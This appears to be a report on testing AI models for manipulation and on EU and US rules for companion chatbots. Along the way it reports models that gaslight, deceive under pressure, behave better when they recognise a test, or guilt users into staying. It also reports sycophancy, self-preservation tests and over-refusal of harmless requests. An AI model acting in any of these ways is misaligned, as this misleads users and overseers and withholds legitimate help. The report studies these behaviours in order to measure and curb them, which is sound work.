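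The evidence should be stronger when a wrong conclusion would do more harm. A developer who starts with even odds and thinks releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay needs the level of evidence in the last row of the table. For a harm that occurs in 1% of conversations, running 915 trials is feasible. For one that occurs once in 100,000, every claim in the table requires more than 100,000 trials, which Kaur uses as a practical ceiling.

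The trials also have to be independent, and test conversations often aren't. If a developer writes 1,000 conversations as ten versions each of 100 situations, the versions of each situation will tend to succeed or fail together. The usual correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions per situation and ρ is the correlation between their results. With a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 conversations are equivalent to only about 526 independent ones.

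Developers sometimes don't make clear what they counted. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts led to a reply judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The model answered each prompt five times, but the card doesn't report how many of those 1,640 replies were harmful. That number would be closer to what users experience, because they receive individual replies.

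A larger problem is that test prompts may not resemble real conversations. Kaur compared two common collections of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts had an average wording similarity of 0.18 with one another, but 0.057 with the real queries. Some difference is expected because these collections are meant to resemble attacks. But a model that passes these tests could still fail often in ordinary use, such as when someone asks for help with an apology.

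Kaur distinguishes behavioural safety, which is refusing particular formulations of a harmful request, from structural safety, which is avoiding the harm however it arises. A model that avoids gaslighting only in conversations like its training data has behavioural safety. To look for structural safety, a developer would change the wording, setting and type of user, then report how much worse the model does on unfamiliar conversations than on familiar ones.

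Better tests can also provide more evidence than larger ones. Suppose an expert can get 90% of seriously manipulative models to gaslight within an afternoon, but only 10% of acceptable ones. If the expert fails with a new model, the odds that it is seriously manipulative fall ninefold. Kaur calculates that a fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence about a harm that occurs once in 1,000 replies. If the expert could get 90% of both kinds of model to gaslight, a failure would provide no evidence about which kind the new model is.

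To measure these success rates, developers need models known to have the fault. The models that Li and colleagues deliberately trained to gaslight would be useful for this, even to a developer who doesn't need the protective data.

### Does the score just rise with general ability?

A model's safety score can also improve because the model has become more capable overall. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the title term to mean presenting such gains as progress in safety. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single ability score for each model, chosen to capture as much of the difference between models as possible. They then calculated how closely each safety test's ranking of the models matched their ranking by ability.

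The correlation between safety and ability was 0.82 for ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Models could do better on either just by knowing more. The correlation was −0.67 for sycophancy, meaning more capable models tended to be more sycophantic, and −0.50 for MACHIAVELLI, which measures harmful and power-seeking behaviour in text adventure games. Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on tests of what a model knows about ethics tend to rise with ability, while scores on tests of what it tends to do may not.

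This affects P in the formula. If a kind of manipulation becomes rarer as models become more capable, a developer could wait for the next model, and a targeted dataset would quickly lose its value. Sycophancy in the models of 2024 showed the opposite pattern. A high correlation with ability weakens the case for separate work on a harm, even if the harm is important.

More recent results suggest that such correlations are unstable. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared models from 2024 and 2025 on a combined score for knowledge. Among 21 models, those with more knowledge did worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44. The correlation weakened to −0.16 across 40 models. An apparent trade-off between two safety tests (a correlation of −0.64 among seven models) disappeared across 18 models. Developers should therefore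 be careful about using a handful of models to predict how a harm will change.

Wang and colleagues also found a scoring flaw in a test where models judge whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. About 53% of the records are unsafe, and the scoring formula gives no direct credit for recognising safe ones. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 real models. A gaslighting filter could similarly get a high score by flagging every sympathetic reply, so developers should always report how often it flags harmless replies.

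Another of the tests counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so an incompetent model can look like a well-behaved one.

### Harmless requests and other side effects

Safety training can make a model refuse requests it should answer, which researchers call over-refusal. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured over-refusal in 21 open models. The models refused between 0.26% and 40.7% of a set of harmless prompts that look risky. Many of the unnecessary refusals concerned persuasion, political disagreement or socially sensitive subjects, which anti-manipulation data would also cover.

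A model can be safe without over-refusing. Across the 21 models, refusing harmless prompts had almost no correlation (−0.03) with complying with harmful ones. Llama 3 8B refused 11.1% of the harmless prompts and complied with 0.3% of the harmful ones, while Qwen 2.5 7B complied with slightly fewer harmful prompts and refused only 0.8% of the harmless ones.

The wording of safe answers in training data can affect how often a model refuses harmless requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) split these answers into a standard refusal and an explanation of what was wrong with the request. Models trained on the explanations alone refused fewer harmless requests and were about as safe. The standard refusals had encouraged models to react to superficial cues, similar to the refusal triggers that Xue and colleagues studied.

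Besides refusing harmless requests, a model trained on anti-manipulation data might stop telling users that they are wrong, soften criticism they asked for, or avoid saying that two people remember an event differently. The harmless requests in the four-way comparison should therefore include reviewing a draft that deserves harsh comments, checking a memory that turns out to be mistaken, and writing a persuasive speech.

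Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, found a side effect that refusal tests would miss. They worked with two models that knew the right answer to a question but gave a false one under pressure, for instance when instructed to please the user. Training the models to answer as if the pressure weren't there removed almost all of this deception, but the models also began to ignore harmless instructions and reveal secrets they had been asked to keep. Neither the deception scores nor standard ability tests detected this side effect, which Tang and Khanna call context blindness.

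The researchers trained the models to acknowledge the pressure in their reasoning and then answer honestly, and added examples of harmless instructions that the models should follow. Deception fell from between 50% and 67% to between 1% and 2.5%, and the models kept following their instructions. However, ten further training steps on deceptive answers could restore most of the deception, so anyone estimating a dataset's value should consider how much more training the model will go through.

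### Ageing tests and crowding

A developer can also train a model, deliberately or not, to do well on one particular test. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) updates the prompts of a 2024 safety test. With the new prompts, 14 models scored an average of 0.06 lower on a scale from 0 to 1, and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.20 lower. The new prompts may be harder, so the drop doesn't prove that developers had trained on the old ones. Either way, a good score on an old test can overstate how safe a model is now.

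GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored perfectly on the updated test only because their developers' filters blocked every prompt before it reached the model. The scores therefore don't show how the models themselves would have replied. In a four-way comparison, developers should switch such filters off to measure the effect of training, then test the whole product separately.

A new dataset also has to compete with many others for attention. *SafetyPrompts*, by Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, reviewed 144 open safety datasets published between June 2018 and December 2024. Of these, 25 covered one narrow aspect of safety, and 15 of the 25 appeared in 2024. Of all 144, 112 were for testing only, and six consisted of good conversations made for training. Targeted training data was therefore scarce despite the large number of safety datasets.

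Developers reported using few of the available open safety datasets. Röttger and colleagues checked the release documents of 29 leading models as of July 2024. Sixteen reported some safety test results, and 13 reported results on at least one open dataset. Together they used 14 open datasets, six of them once. The most popular was TruthfulQA, and Ren and colleagues found that its scores closely follow models' general ability.

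These documents may understate what developers do, since 11 of the 16 releases with safety results relied at least partly on private data. Reporting may also have changed since 2024. Still, researchers who publish a dataset should multiply the benefit it would have if used by the chance that a developer will use it. If that chance is 10%, a dataset that would prevent $1 million of harm if used has an expected benefit of $100,000.

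Crowding is a weaker objection when a developer makes a test or dataset for its own model, because the developer will almost certainly use it. Making it still takes staff time that could have gone to other work, though automation has greatly reduced part of that time.

### How much cheaper have tests become?

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool from Anthropic that builds a test from a written description of a behaviour. One model uses the description to write scenarios. Another plays the user in a conversation with the model under test, and a judge scores the result from 1 to 10. The researchers designed and generated tests for four behaviours in a few days, then ran them on 16 models.

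One of the four was delusional sycophancy, in which a model encourages a user's fantastical or psychotic beliefs. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 did this in 0% of conversations, Kimi K2 Thinking in 2% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 88%. But a Claude model both played the user and judged the replies, so the ranking needs confirmation from another developer's judge.

The researchers tested the tool on models they had instructed to behave in ten odd ways, including flattering users and forming emotional bonds with them. It distinguished nine of these models from the originals. The tenth was instructed to promote itself, which the original already did about as often. Kaur recommends this kind of check, which uses models known to have the fault.

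The best judge's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with human scores on 40 conversations, while the weakest judge's had a correlation of 0.23. The results also depend on which model plays the user. For one odd behaviour, the gap between the altered model and the original was about six points with most models in that role, but one point with GPT-5. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) similarly reports that automated results can depend on the background material a testing model receives. A developer can now generate a gaslighting test quickly, but someone still has to define gaslighting, read a sample of the conversations and check the judge.

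Automation doesn't remove the need for large samples either. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) used Bloom to test whether models try to preserve themselves. It requested 40 scenarios, got 36 usable ones and used the same set for every model. Even if a model passed all 36, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate would be about 8%.

A related tool, Petri, searches for unexpected behaviour across many scenarios and is better suited to finding a fault than to measuring how common it is. Anthropic says that testing a model in a new situation with Petri takes only minutes of a researcher's time. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5 and gave control of it to an independent nonprofit in May 2026. The transfer makes it easier for outsiders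 to run the same checks.

Models may behave better when they recognise a test, and Gupta and colleagues often saw signs of this in the newer Claude models. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and changes meant to make the tests more realistic. Making tests more realistic takes work, so the automated tests that are easiest to build may be the least trustworthy.

These tools have reduced the work of running a first test far more than the work of developing a targeted defence. Models can write training conversations as easily as test scenarios, and Li and colleagues' training runs were short. The laborious parts of a defence are now the four-way comparison, the search for side effects, and repeating both whenever the model changes.

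### When the value is information

A test's value comes from helping a developer make a better decision, and it can be estimated too. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that a gaslighting dataset would bring a net benefit of $500,000 and a 70% chance that general training has already closed the gap, in which case the dataset would lose $100,000. Building it without a test has an expected value of 0.3 × $500,000 − 0.7 × $100,000, or $80,000. With a perfect test first, the developer would build the dataset only if it would bring the benefit, for an expected value of $150,000. The test is therefore worth up to $70,000.

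Now suppose that the chance of a serious gap is only 1%. The developer shouldn't build the dataset without testing first, because it would expect to lose $94,000. But a perfect test would still be worth up to $5,000, and a few days of automated testing may cost less than that. Someone who is confident that general training covers gaslighting can therefore reject the dataset and still support the test. An imperfect test is worth less, and a test is worth nothing to a developer who would make the same decision whatever the result.

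Exploratory research should be held to a similar standard, but the first researchers to study a harm can't fill in the formula because nobody knows how common the harm is, how much damage it does or whether general training prevents it. Li and colleagues' most useful result may be that a refusal test and a toxicity filter could both miss a model trained to gaslight. That would be worth knowing even if no developer trained on their 2,000 conversations. A follow-up study of guilt-tripping would add much less if it again compared treated models only with untreated ones.

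## Should laws and company safety policies name particular kinds of manipulation?

Kundu and colleagues compared training AI on one broad principle with training it on a list of named problems, and lawmakers face much the same choice. Lawyers call a broad requirement, such as "drive safely", a standard, and a precise one, such as a speed limit, a rule. The EU has a general ban on harmful manipulation by AI, while California and New York have set a short list of specific duties for companion chatbots.

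### The EU's general ban

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans a small number of practices outright. Its ban on manipulation applies only when a case meets four conditions at once:

- Someone markets, supplies or uses an AI system.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques have the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision and so leading them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made.
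- The result causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

A companion ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Here too, regulators must show distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not that the system impaired a person's ability to make an informed decision.

The European Commission originally proposed banning only subliminal techniques. The European Parliament's amendments added manipulative and deceptive ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The original wording would not have covered most of the tactics in this debate. A guilt trip, for example, is usually not subliminal, because people notice it.

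The February 2025 *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* explain that the ban on manipulation doesn't require intent. It can apply even if a model learned manipulative techniques from its training data or because human raters scored them highly. But it doesn't apply if the manipulation is incidental and the provider took appropriate preventive measures. A developer that had never tested for manipulation would presumably struggle to show that its measures were appropriate, so the general ban already gives companies some reason to test.

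Significant harm is the hardest condition to meet. The factors the guidelines list are severity, context, scale, the vulnerability of the people affected, and how long the harm lasts and whether it is reversible. Psychological harm counts, as when a companion app makes users emotionally dependent and may contribute to suicidal behaviour. But the effect on individuals must be significant in every case, so a slight harm to millions of people probably wouldn't qualify.

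The chatbot that blamed a failed maths test on a love of travel would almost certainly be legal under Article 5, because its remark, though unfair, led to no harmful decision. The companion apps that used guilt to stop users from leaving are closer to breaking the law. Their technique is clearly manipulative, but a few extra messages aren't a significant harm. Many of these users are lonely, but the guidelines don't count loneliness as a vulnerability under the separate ban on exploiting vulnerabilities, because anyone can experience it. Exploiting loneliness could still break the main ban on manipulation.

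This condition also makes it hard to test a product against the ban before release. Akbulut and colleagues point out that researchers can't ethically cause real harm to volunteers, so their experiments measure lesser outcomes. They argue that developers should also measure manipulative behaviour itself, because it can be reliably observed before anyone uses the product. For example, a developer can count appeals to guilt in a week, even though it may take years to learn whether they contributed to someone's breakdown.

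### Enforcement so far

The bans have applied since February 2025, but authorities could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the fines are so large, the guidelines call for a narrow reading of the bans.

National authorities were slow to prepare. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states were on the Commission's list of contact points (Marcelin, *Enforcement of the AI Act*, 2026). Denmark moved sooner than many and had completed its first inspections for prohibited practices by September, in telemarketing among other sectors (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026).

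An amendment adopted in July 2026 gave the Commission sole responsibility for AI systems that a company builds on its own model, and for those that are part of very large online platforms. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reports that in October the Commission was still consulting on the procedure for such cases, including who may see the evidence and how long it has to impose a fine. The amendment covers ChatGPT and Gemini but generally not a small companion app built on another company's model, so national authorities remain responsible for some of the products most likely to use emotional pressure.

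Other EU laws overlap with the ban. The Digital Services Act prohibits manipulative interface design on online platforms and requires the largest services to assess the risks their design creates. In August 2026, the EU made ChatGPT the first chatbot on its list of services that face closer scrutiny, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026).

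### Manipulation in the EU's Code of Practice

The AI Act has separate obligations for companies that make general-purpose models. If a model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risks, its provider must assess and reduce them. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Its safety chapter names four risks that signatories must always examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

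The Code defines harmful manipulation as strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. An AI-run campaign to swing an election would fit this definition much better than a chatbot that makes one user doubt her memory.

A signatory has to gather evidence about the risk, test its model, work out how harm could occur and estimate how likely and severe it would be. It then compares the result with risk levels it defined in advance. If the risk is unacceptable, it must add safeguards or hold back the model. It also sends the EU's AI Office a report on the model, keeps monitoring after release and reports serious incidents. Besides the four named risks, it must look for others that its model might pose.

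The Code therefore names manipulation but not its varieties, and it leaves much of the choice of test to the company. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* found that the model that manipulates most in one setting may manipulate least in another, so a company could carefully study political persuasion and never find out whether its model encourages dependence.

Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, get access to models and fine their providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), and an official promised "constructive dialogue" in Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. These talks could help the office learn which tests are informative, but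 outsiders may never see what it concludes.

### Three company policies

Leading developers also publish frameworks for severe risks. These typically set capability thresholds at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have each treated manipulation differently in theirs.

Google DeepMind gave harmful manipulation its own threshold in September 2025. A model reaches it if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, enough that it could reasonably be expected to cause harm on a severe scale. The company judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the threshold, and Akbulut and colleagues' experiments extend the work behind that judgement. But such experiments are hard to connect to a threshold of this kind, because no formula converts changed beliefs about an imaginary investment into an expected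 amount of severe real-world harm.

OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Persuasion had been one of four categories in the first version, from December 2023. The revised framework covers capabilities that could cause severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be plausible, measurable, new and either sudden or irreversible. OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through its Model Spec, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

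Ten days after publishing the revision, OpenAI finished releasing the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Keeping the persuasion category probably wouldn't have prevented this, because that category concerned a model's power to change beliefs, and the update's main fault was agreeing with beliefs users already held. But the incident does show a weakness in relying on the Model Spec instead, because OpenAI had no release test for its rule against sycophancy.

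The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be dangerous, but it set no threshold because the company thought the capability wasn't well enough understood. Anthropic relies more on a general standard of behaviour. Its 2026 constitution tells Claude to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments, and not to manipulate users against their interests, even if a business instructs it to. The constitution mentions false urgency and threats only as examples of such manipulation.

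Whether a framework names manipulation is a poor guide to how a chatbot treats its users. Thresholds for severe harm are designed for cases such as a mass influence campaign, and a model could stay far below them while regularly flattering people into bad decisions. The tests a model must pass before each release matter more for everyday manipulation. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework but later made emotional reliance a standard release test, and that test probably helps lonely users more than the removal of persuasion hurt them.

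### What US states require of companion chatbots

New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's, known as SB 243, in January 2026.

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship, for instance by remembering past conversations and asking unprompted questions about feelings | Chatbots with human-like replies that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship |
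| Telling users it isn't human | At the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and every three hours | Whenever a reasonable person could be misled |
| Extra duties for minors | None | If the company knows the user is a minor, a reminder every three hours to take a break, and measures against sexually explicit content |
| Suicide and self-harm | Reasonable efforts to detect signs of either and refer users to crisis services | A published procedure for preventing harmful content and referring users to crisis services |
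| Enforcement | The attorney general, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day | Lawsuits by people who suffer an injury, for at least $1,000 per violation |

Both laws exempt bots used only for customer service, and California's also exempts many video game characters and voice assistants. From July 2027, California will require companies to file annual reports that include how often they referred users to crisis services. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, notes that users can sue without waiting for a regulator to act, and lists Connecticut's SB 5 as a further constraint on companion apps.

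Neither New York's law nor California's mentions guilt-tripping, gaslighting or flattery. An earlier draft of SB 243 would have required companies to take steps against unpredictable rewards, like those in slot machines, but legislators removed that requirement. An outsider can check most of the duties that remain. Anyone can keep a chat open for three hours and see whether a reminder appears, but proving that a company designed its app's rewards to be addictive would require internal documents or a large experiment.

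Washington's House Bill 2225, introduced in 2026, shows that legislators can name specific tactics. It targets "manipulative engagement techniques" used on minors, such as excessive praise meant to build attachment and simulated loneliness or guilt when a user tries to leave. The second example closely matches what De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps. A regulator could check for it by repeating their study, which would mean saying goodbye a few hundred times and reading the replies.

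### Rules against standards

A standard's main attraction is that it can apply to tactics nobody has thought of yet. Older general laws were applied to companion chatbots before most laws written specifically for them existed. Mills counts a €5 million privacy fine and settlements in five wrongful-death cases among the legal actions companion platforms faced within 14 months. But general laws don't necessarily address the manipulation itself. When Italy fined the companion app Replika, for example, it cited the app's age checks.

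Broadly worded standards can also leave unexpected gaps. The European Commission examined 3,791 reported AI incidents from January 2024 to May 2025 for its first annual review of the AI Act's bans. Its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) concludes that the bans on manipulation and exploitation don't cover systems that generate sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material, because such systems don't manipulate the victims into harmful behaviour. Legislators therefore added specific bans, which apply from 2 December 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

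The next table applies the general ban and California's rules to cases like those in the dispute over coverage. The answers are informed guesses, since courts have had little chance to interpret either law.

| What the chatbot does | EU ban on manipulation | California's SB 243 |
|---|---|---|
| Tells an adult, without evidence, that she misremembers things | Unlikely to apply, because the harm is too small | No relevant duty |
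| Uses guilt to keep an adult from leaving | Applies only if serious harm is likely | No relevant duty |
| Encourages a dependent user to harm himself | Probably applies | Breach if the company has no adequate procedure |
| Never tells a 14-year-old to take a break in a four-hour chat | Unlikely to apply on its own | Breach if the company knows the user's age |

Neither approach covers the first case, and perhaps neither should. A law that punished every unfounded remark about a user's memory would also threaten honest disagreement, and companies might respond by making their chatbots evasive. Training and testing can discourage small harms that aren't worth a lawsuit.

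Both the company and a parent can easily check compliance with the rule in the last case. But a company can send every reminder on time and still let its chatbot beg the child to stay. Rules may also miss products that fall outside their definitions. The maker of a chatbot marketed as a homework helper could argue that it isn't a companion chatbot, even if it becomes a child's closest confidant.

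Detailed rules work best when a harm is common, takes a recognisable form and has a known remedy. A rule to refer suicidal users to a crisis service fits these conditions fairly well. A rule against gaslighting doesn't, because researchers disagree about which replies count as gaslighting, and a reply that gaslights one user may fairly correct another.

### How far does the comparison with judges go?

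Written principles for AI raise many of the same problems as standards in law. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) argues that AI models are much like judges. A judge in a new case looks first to statutes and earlier decisions, then to considerations such as justice or policy if several answers remain open. A model relies on patterns in its training data, and developers add principles to guide it when the most likely reply isn't the best one.

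Caputo draws on two theories of law. Ronald Dworkin held that judges should interpret the law in light of its underlying principles, which Caputo relates to constitutional AI. Cass Sunstein describes legal reasoning as analogy from one case to another, which resembles methods that guide a model with a collection of decided examples. On this view, rules and cases support each other, because applying a rule to varied cases gradually clarifies its meaning.

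A developer, a regulator or a model can learn very little from the rule "Don't manipulate people" about the case of the woman who wanted help apologising to her sister. They would learn much more from a few dozen examples of acceptable and unacceptable replies, and this wouldn't require a complete list of tactics. The Commission's guidelines on Article 5 already give examples of both acceptable and unacceptable conduct.

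The comparison with judges is weaker in other respects. A judge publishes reasons, and a higher court can overturn the decision. Nobody reviews most of the millions of decisions a chatbot may make in a day, and a single fault in its training can affect all of them. Judges sometimes ignore the law but rarely describe their own rulings as illegal, whereas some of Kabir and Tiganj's models recognised a violation and committed it anyway.

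Training principles can also safely be vaguer than laws. People and companies need fair warning before a state fines them, which is why the Commission wants a narrow reading of Article 5. A model needs no such warning, so a developer can train it to avoid anything that even resembles manipulation. If the training goes too far, the result is a less useful chatbot rather than an unjust punishment. A principle too vague for a law may therefore still work well in training, so the success of broad principles there is only weak evidence for broad laws.

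Developers can also build up cases much faster than courts. They can write thousands of examples in a day and retrain the model if the results are poor. A court has to wait for someone to sue, and its first important decision on AI manipulation may concern a model that nobody uses any more.

### A general ban with a changeable list of tests

Lawmakers could keep a general ban on harmful manipulation and have a regulator maintain a separate list of behaviours that developers must test for, such as sycophancy and encouraging dependence. Failing a test wouldn't automatically be illegal, but the company would have to publish the result and explain its response. This arrangement would have been useful in the GPT-4o case.

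The EU already has much of this in a looser form. The Code of Practice requires signatories to examine manipulation, and Article 5 prohibits the worst of it. The EU still lacks a regularly updated list that distinguishes between kinds of manipulation.

The EU can update some of its rules much faster than others. Only the European Parliament and the member states' governments can change the bans in Article 5. The Commission reviews the bans each year and considers proposing a new one only if a practice undermines EU values or fundamental rights, the existing bans don't cover it, and other EU laws leave a gap. In its first review, just over 10% of the 547 people and organisations that responded to a consultation suggested new bans. Several raised addictive design, and AI companions were a recurring concern. The Commission decided that the existing bans covered the most harmful cases and that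 it would monitor the rest.

The Commission has more freedom with the Act's list of high-risk uses, which are legal but must meet extra requirements. It can add a use without new legislation if the use falls within one of eight areas and is at least as risky as those already listed. When one member state asked whether self-help chatbots should be on the list, the Commission replied that most of them don't fit any of the current uses, and again chose to gather more evidence. Even a flexible list can exclude a new harm if legislators set its categories before the harm appeared.

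That caution is reasonable for a ban, which could remove useful products from the market if it were mistaken, but much less so for a test, which costs little and removes nothing. A kind of manipulation could join the list once there is credible evidence that released models do it, existing tests miss it, and independent judges can agree reasonably well on what counts. It could leave the list once several generations of models had passed its test, or once another test reliably predicted the results.

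Someone has to decide which kinds of manipulation to name. Companies see new problems first because they have access to the conversations, but OpenAI's experience shows that they may not act on a risk they have already discussed. Legislators have the most authority but act the most slowly. In the EU, the AI Office could keep the list, with advice from the AI Act's scientific panel of independent experts, and publish its reasons for each addition or refusal. US states have no equivalent body for companion chatbots, so the choice falls to legislatures and, through lawsuits, the courts.

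An official list would also tempt developers to train models for the tests on it. The regulator could reduce this risk by publishing what each test measures while keeping the test conversations private and replacing them regularly. It should also leave developers some room to look for problems that aren't on the list, because companies that treat the list as complete won't measure kinds of manipulation that haven't been named yet.
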